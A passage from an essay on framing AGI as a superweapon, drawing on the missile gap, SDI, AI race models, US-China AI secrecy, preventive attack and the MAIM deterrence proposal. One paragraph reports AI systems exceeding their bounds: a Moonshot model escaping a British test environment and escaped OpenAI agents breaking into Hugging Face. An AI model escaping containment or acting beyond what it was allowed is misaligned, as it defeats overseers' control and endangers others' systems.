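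Khrushchev's false boast of being ahead in missiles provoked the stronger United States into a response that left the Soviet Union further behind. The American prediction came closer to fulfilling itself. The Soviet Union did reach the 200 missiles that the Air Force had expected, though about three years late, and may have built some of them because of what the Americans did in the meantime.

McNamara later took this view of the arms race in general. In 1967 he warned of an "action-reaction phenomenon", according to the University of Toronto Libraries' *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*. If the United States built a heavy missile defence, he said, the Soviet Union would add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. In 1983 Reagan proposed a much more ambitious defence.

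### Reagan's shield

Reagan announced the plan on 23 March 1983. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on lasers, interceptors and other anti-missile weapons, some of which would be based in space. Critics called it Star Wars. Within days, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the Americans of spurring a strategic arms race. His government argued that the United States wanted to be able to strike first without suffering retaliation. A shield too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American one.

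Moscow's public alarm was much greater than its immediate response to SDI. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* notes that most early accounts of SDI relied on American sources. The best Soviet evidence comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Podvig used them in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) to reconstruct what the Soviet government decided and when.

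In the third quarter of 1983 the commission that oversaw the Soviet defence industry planned about 20 meetings, none of them on anything connected to Reagan's speech. That August Moscow proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and stopped testing anti-satellite weapons, but both steps extended earlier policies. Soviet officials reacted much faster to hardware. In November 1984 the United States carried out its second test of an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter, a weapon that was not part of SDI. Two weeks later, on 27 November, the Soviets approved a similar weapon of their own.

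The main Soviet response to SDI came on 15 July 1985, when the leadership approved two large research programmes. D-20 covered ground-based defences, and SK-1000 covered weapons in space. They were meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union decided to build a multi-layered defence. Most of the projects in them already existed, although the programmes looked like a match for SDI. SK-1000 included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite programme of the time, as well as the Mir space station, and Podvig thinks the industry bundled them together to secure funding more reliably.

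Few Soviet experts thought the American plan would work soon. A commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had reason to doubt such weapons, since their own programme to shoot down warheads with lasers had ended in failure in 1978. The defence industry kept asking for money anyway, and leaders who worried that missile defences would be destabilising had no alternative plan. The industry's requests for money explain the 1985 package better than any belief in Reagan's shield does.

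An alternative emerged after the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, where Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American defence. In July 1987 the Defence Council, the leadership's body for military policy, received plans for missiles that would burn their fuel faster, giving the defence less time to hit them, or spin so that a laser could not heat one spot. Another design had up to ten separate second stages, so that a single missile would quickly become many targets. The plans relied almost entirely on proven technology.

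The other part of the plan was to attack the satellites. The programme for this, Kontseptsiya-R, cost about 5% as much as D-20 and less than 1% as much as SK-1000, according to Soviet estimates. The engineers kept the missile measures as contingency plans in case arms control failed, and never put them into service. Podvig argues that knowing they could defeat SDI gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their arsenal. In 1987 they stopped insisting on limits to SDI.

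Meanwhile, the older projects lost support. Soviet engineers had rushed to launch a test spacecraft for a laser weapon called Skif, but by early 1987 the leadership feared embarrassment in the arms talks and had them cancel the weapon-related experiments. The spacecraft launched in May without those experiments and failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

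Some people still credit SDI with ending the Cold War by forcing Moscow into a contest it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, always felt it had played some role, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig finds no evidence that SDI added substantially to the Soviet military burden, or that Moscow considered trading missiles for limits on it before 1987. His judgement on cost is less certain than his chronology, because Soviet budget figures are unreliable and he had to rely on signs such as flight tests and deployed hardware. But the economic argument depends on heavy new Soviet spending, and few of the Soviet projects were new.

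SDI did make the Soviet Union work harder on missiles. A glider designed to evade defences flew in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 as part of its response to a later American missile defence. So McNamara was right that defences would provoke efforts to overcome them, though the Soviet efforts cost much less than he had feared.

### Four conditions

These cases and the atomic bomb differ in whether the country making the claim spent money to back it, and in whether its rival believed the claim, had a cheap counter, and could afford a large response.

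| Claim | Believed? | Money behind it? | Cheap counter? | Could the rival afford to respond? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The atomic bomb, after Hiroshima | Yes, that it worked | Yes, a great deal | No | Only at great sacrifice | Soviet crash programme |
| Soviet missile superiority, 1957–61 | Widely, until 1961 | Some, but for very few missiles | Partly, by keeping bombers on alert | Yes | Large American build-up |
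| SDI, 1983–87 | By few Soviet experts | Yes, for research | Yes | Doubtful, and never tested | Mostly existing projects, then cheap countermeasures |

The rival's belief that the weapon would be decisive and its lack of a cheap counter fit the pattern better than the money behind the claim or the rival's wealth. Khrushchev put little money behind his boast and provoked a large response, while SDI was a real programme and provoked a small one. The Soviet Union responded far more strongly to the atomic bomb in 1946, when it was devastated by war, than to SDI in 1985, when it was richer. Three cases cannot show whether belief or the lack of a counter matters more. The two are also hard to separate, because people who know how to defeat a weapon are less likely to think it decisive.

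Expert disagreement about whether AGI would be decisive makes SDI look like the closer precedent, but the missile build-up also went ahead despite disagreement. The US Army and Navy gave low estimates of Soviet strength, but the high estimates prevailed in politics because powerful people found them useful. In the Soviet Union, sceptics of SDI won only after arms control gave Gorbachev a reason to side with them.

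If China responds to American claims about AGI as the Soviet Union did to SDI, its ministries and companies will present existing projects as the answer, and foreign observers who count those projects will overestimate the response. A useful test would compare what Beijing started or enlarged after the claims with what it had already planned.

China could cheaply counter an American lead in AI by imitation. Its companies can copy published methods and build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. While that works, second place is tolerable and a crash programme is harder to justify. But imitation differs from spinning missiles, which made the American shield useless without Moscow having to build its own. A copied AI is useful only if it is good enough when the leader tries to exploit its advantage, and a copy of last year's model may not be if superintelligence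 arrives through an intelligence explosion. Soviet engineers also took about four years to settle on a full set of countermeasures, whereas a rapid explosion might leave only months to prepare.

Cheap countermeasures can be dangerous, too. Kontseptsiya-R was a Soviet plan to destroy American satellites, and Podvig thinks anti-satellite weapons would have made the nuclear balance less stable if the arms talks had failed. The equivalent for AI would be sabotaging the leader's data centres.

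Cost is unlikely to restrain China as it might have restrained the Soviet Union, because China's economy is much larger relative to America's. These cases suggest that China's response will be limited while its companies can keep up cheaply and its leaders doubt that AGI is decisive. The response would probably be large if something as convincing as Hiroshima removed that doubt and Chinese companies could no longer keep up by imitation.

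The missile gap also suggests that China could provoke the arms race. A Chinese official who exaggerated his country's progress towards AGI, perhaps to impress or deter Washington, might set off an American build-up that he could not stop by telling the truth. Satellites could photograph Chinese data centres but not reveal what the models inside them can do, so American analysts might take longer to discover the bluff than they took to discover the Soviet one in 1961.

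## How secrecy spreads between rivals

Satellites helped expose Khrushchev's bluff, but they are much less useful for judging AI models, so foreign analysts depend largely on what developers publish and release. A government that treats AI as a strategic weapon has reason to cut off that information, and its rival then has to guess how capable the models are.

### The loop

The secrecy loop starts when officials or company heads describe advanced AI as a weapon that could decide the contest between states. Governments guard their weapons, so research papers stop appearing, the best models go only to approved users, and engineers need permission to travel. Analysts in the rival country can then no longer track progress closely. Suppose they could once estimate from published work that the other side's best model was three to nine months behind their own, and now they can say only that it is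 zero to twelve months behind. Their middle estimate is still six months, but a planner who prepares for the worst case now assumes no lead instead of a three-month one.

The planner's government speeds up its AI development. It also spies more, because spying is now its best source of information, and hides its research in case the first government is close enough to use it. The first government catches some of the spies, notices the secrecy, and concludes that it was right to treat AI as a weapon.

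Secrecy can hide how far a project has got while revealing that it exists. Flerov, for example, inferred that there was an American bomb programme because American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. A rival in that position has reason to worry but too little information to be reassured.

All this makes openness look like the obvious remedy, but formal models of technology races support it only in some conditions.

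### Why knowing more can be worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, x, between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

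Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. People who call AGI a superweapon are in effect saying that e is high.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing its own level of safety. It depends on what the teams know. With two teams, and with safety never going above 1, the results are:

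- If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, both choose s = µ/(2e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/(1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public, the winner's safety is s = Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between them.

Secrecy between rivals resembles the middle case because each government knows its own programme but not the other's. The table shows the formulas' results for a few pairs of teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

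| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 and 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 and 0 | 50% | 0% |

Openness reduces the risk in an uneven race, because the weaker team can see that cutting corners is not worthwhile and the stronger team has room to be careful. In an even race, openness greatly increases the risk, because each team gives up its precautions to get in front. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk with these values is about 33% under secrecy and 42% under openness. It would be zero if the teams did not even know their own capabilities.

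Other values favour openness. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, so that taking risks counts for more than ability, the average risk is about 78% under secrecy and 67% under openness. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that sharing information helps when enmity and the importance of capability are both low, and that it may be better to keep knowledge secret when either is high. This is a problem for critics of the superweapon framing, because if AGI really would let its first owner dominate, and the two countries were nearly level, publishing everything might increase the risk.

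The model leaves out the causes of the loop, however. Its teams know the true range of capabilities, so they never imagine a rival stronger than any that could exist. They also respond to average outcomes rather than prepare for the worst. No team spies, and secrecy has no drawbacks, though Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that it can get in the way of the trust needed for an agreement.

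A government can't choose their safest case, in which teams don't know their own capabilities. They thought it close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that can test each new model against the last now know more about their own capabilities.

### How much a small lead matters

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability

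exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

In the model, m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.5 wins 73% of the time when m is 2 and 95% when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness was safer at low values of m and secrecy at high ones. In their main illustration, with enmity at 0.9, the switch came at about m = 6. When two states know they are evenly matched and a tiny lead decides the race, both have a strong reason to cut corners. Once luck plays a larger part, cutting corners gains them little, and both soon become careful. A state that cannot see its rival changes its behaviour more slowly, because it has no reason to think the two are evenly matched.

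Decisiveness here is a feature of the race, unlike a decisive strategic advantage, which concerns the prize. The prize enters the model through enmity, because losing is worse if the technology brings its owner great power. Claiming that AGI will give its owner dominance therefore raises enmity, while claiming that a known recipe will soon produce AGI raises decisiveness. Believing either claim generally makes the race more dangerous, but high decisiveness also makes openness backfire.

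Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could add needless risk. Their example was excitement about large language models, which they contrasted with the views of experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Many forecasts have since become much shorter, which weakens the example, but the warning still applies to anyone who exaggerates how clear the path is.

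They illustrate their results with historical cases. They argue that Moscow might have prevented a dangerous race during the missile gap by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. Sputnik was a public demonstration between close rivals, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. These cases are only illustrations, and South Africa's neighbours could hardly have built a bomb anyway.

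Emery-Xu and colleagues left for later work the version of the model that would best fit the superweapon framing. They suggested that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive, even if the state itself disagrees. A Chinese official who regarded American talk of AGI as fantasy could still expect that Americans who believed it would take risks, and might decide that China had to move at least as fast.

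They also considered races in which the loser's accidents matter, for example because both countries test dangerous systems along the way. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know their own capabilities choose up to 45% less safety than if only the winner's counted. AI already resembles this case. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot got past the limits of a British government test environment in August 2026, a month after escaped OpenAI agents had broken into the model repository Hugging Face. If countries hid such accidents, they couldn't learn from each other's.

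The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* implies that, between moderately hostile states, the one behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Spying, or free publication by the leader, could therefore bring about the danger by helping it catch up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a study in which a wide gap raises the risk when enmity is high. The more the superweapon framing increases enmity, the less safe it is to keep a rival far behind. *The IAEA Solution* describes a possible remedy, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. A leader cannot make this deal if it treats all its AI research as a military secret.

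### What the two countries have closed

The United States and China have both become more secretive about AI since 2025, in different ways. American companies have limited who can use their strongest models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and lets selected organisations use it for defensive security work.

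China's restrictions began with travel by AI staff. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States because of worries about data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. By May 2026 the authorities were requiring some people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The sources said officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just their seniority.

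In September the State Council, China's cabinet, brought into force rules that allow exit bans on citizens who break technology export regulations. A political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) warned that the authorities could define the offences vaguely. Later that month, officials told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children would also need permission to leave the country, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

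China then considered limiting foreign access to its AI models. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) describes a month of meetings in which the commerce ministry discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, including for models they had not yet released. Alibaba also banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July.

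On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list. Exporters had to start registering transfers immediately, before the rules were final, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls unprecedented. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), 23 of the 40 relate to AI. The thresholds for large models include 10²⁶ computing operations, two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. If the final rules keep these thresholds, the controls will cover the models from which foreigners can learn the most about China's progress.

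Evidence of spying is harder to judge, since each side has accused the other of stealing AI model capabilities and both have reasons to exaggerate. Stealing makes more sense when a rival keeps its best work closed, since anyone can download an open model.

### What remains open

China still publishes far more than would be expected of a country caught in a secrecy spiral. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a clampdown since DeepSeek released a capable open-weight model in January 2025, yet open releases kept coming. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and controllability. Webster thinks Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

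American pressure even seems to have encouraged openness. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that open-weight models have helped China under American export controls by promoting innovation at home and letting Chinese AI spread abroad without an export licence. For example, Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model partly funded by the government, is built on a DeepSeek model. So a country that feels restricted may publish more, at least while it is behind and needs foreign users.

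China's open models have not done much to reassure Washington. Homeland Security Newswire describes months of argument there over whether to ban or restrict Chinese models, including ones that Americans could download and inspect. The last step in the secrecy loop, in which one side reads the other's secrecy as hostile, adds less suspicion than it seems to, because many Americans were already suspicious of China when its models were open.

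Rendall and colleagues, writing before the October proposal, saw nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, but they expected a race to promote secrecy and make it harder for the public to debate the risks. The proposal weakens their observation only somewhat, because the commerce ministry says most AI technologies will remain eligible for export, and foreigners can still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing could shut off the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

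### Which closures the framing explains

Only some of this secrecy could come from a belief that AGI is a superweapon, because companies and governments have other reasons to keep their work private.

Fear of misuse explains much of this secrecy. Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview because criminals could use it for hacking, and would have the same reason to restrict it even if China had no AI industry. Chinese companies have begun to act similarly. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba released its newest flagship model without its weights. CrowdStrike, a security company, had reported a month earlier that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

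Commerce explains more of it. Alibaba gives up revenue when it lets people run its best model for free, so it might have withheld the weights even if hackers had no interest in them. The travel limits protect companies as well as the state. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, said it was hardly surprising that China wanted to stop people leaving when American companies were offering them the salaries of sports stars. According to InternetUA, officials' fears of losing technology and talent grew after Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the deal and reportedly barred two founders from leaving China. But the unnamed sources in The Straits Times said the wider travel limits were not necessarily linked to the Manus case.

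Beijing's advice against travel to the United States came two months after DeepSeek's breakthrough showed that Chinese companies had something worth stealing. Beijing had already restricted travel by nuclear scientists and state executives for years, so it was extending an old policy to a newly valuable industry.

The October proposal comes closest to treating AI as a strategic weapon, since it would ban exports of tools for attacking infrastructure, government networks or military targets. But ChinaTalk points out that the export list has lately consisted mostly of technologies that give China leverage over other countries, such as those for processing rare earths and making magnets and batteries. Adding AI to that list suggests that Beijing regards it as a bargaining chip. So does the exemption for online access, which would let foreigners keep using the models while China kept the technology.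 A government that feared giving its enemies a superweapon would probably want to cut off their use of it too.

The best evidence that one country's secrecy encourages the other's comes from the July talks. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that concern about American models such as Mythos strengthened Beijing's efforts to protect its own. This suggests that the American models' capabilities were enough to prompt the response, without any declaration about AGI.

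American caution could have made that concern worse. Limiting Mythos to selected organisations was meant to protect people from hackers, but a Chinese security official who cannot test the model has to guess what it could do to Chinese networks. In September the state security minister called Mythos a danger to the country's critical infrastructure. Restrictions caused a similar problem outside China when Hugging Face investigated the July attack and used one of Z.ai's open-weight models because the more tightly restricted American ones had proved less useful.

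## How the framing encourages preventive attack

A Chinese official unsure what an American model could do to his country's networks will probably start by improving their defences. If he also believes that a later model will leave China permanently at America's mercy, he has a reason to consider destroying the data centres before the Americans finish training it. That would be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack answers a strike that seems imminent, though writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably.

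### The commitment problem

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared under a settlement. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise later. The state that is falling behind may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. Dale Copeland similarly argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars typically begin with a powerful state that expects a deep decline. German leaders who feared Russia's growth before 1914 are one of his main examples.

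Some illustrative numbers show how talk about AGI enters into this. Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 1, and one of them is behind in AI. It would win a war today with probability 0.5, and the war would cost it 0.2, so fighting now is worth 0.3. If it waits and AGI turns out to be decisive, it can expect only 0.1. If AGI turns out to be an ordinary technology, it can expect 0.5. Let q be its estimate of the probability that AGI is decisive. Waiting is then worth

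0.1q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.4q

and attacking pays when this is less than 0.3, which happens when q is above 0.5. A government that puts the probability at 30% will wait, because waiting is worth 0.38. If something persuades it that the probability is 60%, waiting is worth 0.26 and it attacks, although neither army has changed and nobody has built AGI.

If the leading state would also lose 0.2 by going to war, fighting is worth 0.3 to each state, and both would do better with a deal that gave 0.4 to the state behind and 0.6 to the leader. But if AGI is decisive, the government of the state behind knows that the leader will later be able to take 0.9.

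The 0.1 in this example depends on how the weaker state expects a dominant rival to behave. If Chinese leaders expected a dominant America to leave them 0.35, they would not attack even if they were certain that AGI was decisive. So the superweapon framing can make an attack more likely by raising q, as Aschenbrenner's essays mostly do, and by making the future under a dominant rival look worse, as official talk of global dominance does. The effects multiply, because a leader who is sure that AGI won't be decisive has no reason to care how a rival that owned it would behave.

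In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders who faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI might plausibly feel the same way. But he also gives reasons why they might not want to attack. They might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, copy it, and put it to better use, in which case they would rather spy on American laboratories than destroy them. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

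### Beliefs about AGI and the risk of attack

Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about the speed of progress towards AGI matter more for deterrence than the actual speed. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (later retitled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*), by his RAND colleagues Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework of the variables that affect the risk of such an attack and applies it to AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarized their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". The RAND researchers are not predicting a war, and Burdette and Mueller co-wrote a 2025 article called "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't".

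Import AI took a question from the study: if leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to attack, might it be safer not to tell them about it and hope that the technology brings stability when it arrives? This concern extends beyond the exaggeration that most critics of the superweapon framing object to, because in the example above a true claim that AGI will be decisive raises q as much as a false one does. Silence would not work for long, though, since a government that missed the warnings would eventually see what AI could do, perhaps when it had less time to think.

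Mueller gives the narrower advice that a state leading the race against an insecure rival should avoid "overselling the game-changing military and coercive potential of AGI". He doubts that Washington could do much to lower expectations even if it tried, because companies and individuals seeking investment have a strong incentive to raise them and more influence than Washington over what people think of AGI.

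Governments that believe AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage might also choose a third response, between racing and war. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that each government might deploy an unfinished and unsafe AGI to keep its rival from deploying one first.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

"Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed using the threat of preventive attack to create stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

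Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival makes an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance in AI, especially by racing to superintelligence. The methods range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also includes strikes on the energy supply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat deters such bids, because a government that expects its rivals to wreck a project has little reason to start it. They think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They also advise states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, and to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

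Katzke and Futerman argue in "The Manhattan Trap" that the same risk of attack is a reason to negotiate a halt, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors think governments can manage that risk and even rely on it.

MAIM depends on the superweapon framing. If rivals did not believe that superintelligence would be decisive, they would not risk a war to stop it, and the threat would be empty. MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, so a government that launches no missiles is safe. Under MAIM, states threaten to attack first, in response to research, so each government has to judge whether the other's research has gone too far. The previous section described how much harder that judgement is becoming.

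### Unclear triggers

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has objected that MAIM lacks a red line that both sides would recognise in advance. This is a serious problem because American companies release stronger models every few months for ordinary business reasons, and no single release marks the start of a bid for dominance. According to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the emergence of AGI might be neither discrete nor observable. A Chinese government waiting for a clear signal might never get one, or might mistake a routine training run for one.

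Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, considers this ambiguity the main danger. She thinks a long period in which neither side knows how close the other is would invite miscalculation, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed is itself destabilising, because it makes companies and governments cut corners. Both could be right, because Kreps's argument requires the race to be transparent as well as fast, and governments that fear sabotage are likely to hide their best work.

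MAIM's defenders can reply that deterrence doesn't always need a precise line. Mueller points out that if a government states exactly what would make it retaliate, a rival can safely go right up to that point, whereas a vaguer threat may keep it further away. Vague threats work best when the rival can easily keep its distance. A state that fears crossing a border by mistake can keep its soldiers well back, but American AI companies move towards superintelligence just by improving their products. To stay well clear of an unstated line, Washington would have to restrain an industry on which the US stock market and the government's economic plans heavily depend.

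### Whether sabotage would work

In a 2025 essay, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that mutual sabotage would work, partly because a government could not count on detecting a rival's progress in time or on stopping it. The size of the American AI industry supports their doubt. Mueller notes that crippling it with missiles would take more than a few small strikes, since it has many sites, companies and suppliers, and an attacker would also have to deal with copies of the models.

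Sabotage can tempt a government even when it is unreliable. In the earlier example, if the weaker state believes there is a 60% chance that AGI is decisive, waiting is worth 0.26 and open war 0.3. Suppose the state could also attempt sabotage that would restore its prospects to 0.5 if it succeeded and leave them unchanged if it failed. With a 50% chance of success, sabotage is worth 0.38 before subtracting its drawbacks. If those drawbacks, including the risk of escalation, amount to less than 0.08, sabotage is better than war.

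| Belief that AGI is decisive | Value of waiting | Value of open war | Value of sabotage before its costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

A government that puts the chance at only 25% would never start a war in this example, but it might try sabotage if it expected to lose less than 0.05 by doing so. So it takes much less alarm about AGI to justify a covert cyberattack than a war. If companies could repair the damage quickly, leaving only a 10% chance of lasting success, this government's gain from sabotage would fall from 0.05 to 0.01. Resilience therefore makes sabotage much less tempting, though Mueller warns that it can't remove the temptation when attackers would lose very little.

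Threats of retaliation are also weaker against sabotage than against an invasion. The victim may not know who did it. Even if it does, threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because that state would be glad to lose its own data centres if its rival lost better ones. Mueller and two colleagues have compared this to giving up a rook for the opponent's queen in chess. A threat to answer a corrupted training run with missiles would be more frightening but less credible. A small attack can still grow into a large war if the victim traces it and hits back harder.

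RAND researchers have proposed relying on resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they recommend making the American AI industry hard to disrupt, which would discourage attacks without slowing its progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, published in a RAND newsletter, likewise proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

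Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, which works only if each side can sabotage the other's data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are willing to leave American infrastructure vulnerable to reassure rivals. Mueller points out that a state cannot maximise both its protection and its vulnerability, and that private companies own most of the infrastructure and would have to agree to leave it exposed. But a well-protected American project could look even more threatening to Beijing, which would have lost a way to stop it. Mueller thinks most protective measures would cause less fear than that, since hardening a data centre adds little to a country's ability to attack. He is right about the hardening itself, but if AGI really were decisive, Beijing would still worry about what the Americans were training there.

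### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon, who explained in 1995 why a declining state might attack, does not think AGI will give nuclear powers that reason to attack. His chapter in Kreps and colleagues argues that a state with AGI still could not invade or dictate to a rival that could destroy some of its cities. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and an AGI that multiplied the American economy would not change that.

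To escape this position, the state with AGI would need either a defence that stopped almost every warhead or a first strike that destroyed the rival's arsenal. Fearon thinks the defence is even less likely than the strike, because a rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably or smuggle small bombs into the country in advance. He notes that Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

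A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously. Even with excellent sensors, it would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 targets would have about a 13% chance of destroying them all. The defender can add decoys, move submarines into inland lakes, or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon also doubts that an AGI could reliably estimate its own chances, so a leader could never be confident that the attack would work.

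He expects confrontations between nuclear powers to still resemble auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can win even if its army is weaker. AGI might therefore help a country seize marginal territory or improve its chances in a fight over Taiwan, but it would not make that country supreme.

Fearon compares some predictions about AGI to Calvinball, the *Calvin and Hobbes* game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, he argues, no defence is possible, and the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing for such powers would make no sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with them. An extreme enough version of the superweapon framing is therefore an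 argument for preventive war against everyone, including the laboratories of the country making the claim.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and a former White House technology official also told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that secure nuclear forces would limit what any lead in AGI could achieve. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, claims that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, few commentators have addressed the question as explicitly as he has, and if he is right, the first country with AGI could quickly become the only nuclear power and demand tribute or annex territory.

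Fearon's case is stronger on present evidence because it relies on known weapons and countermeasures, while Aschenbrenner's relies on machines that nobody has built. But Fearon assumes that the threatened country maintains its nuclear forces well and has time to respond. He accepts that AGI might make an existing arsenal more vulnerable for a while, and that trying to fix this could be dangerous. A rapid intelligence explosion would leave less time to build new submarines and decoys than he seems to expect.

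The larger limitation is that leaders may not believe Fearon. If they did, q in the earlier example would fall towards zero and they would have no reason to attack. But a government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent could still attack to save it, and Brundage thinks such a government might feel an "imperative to strike first".

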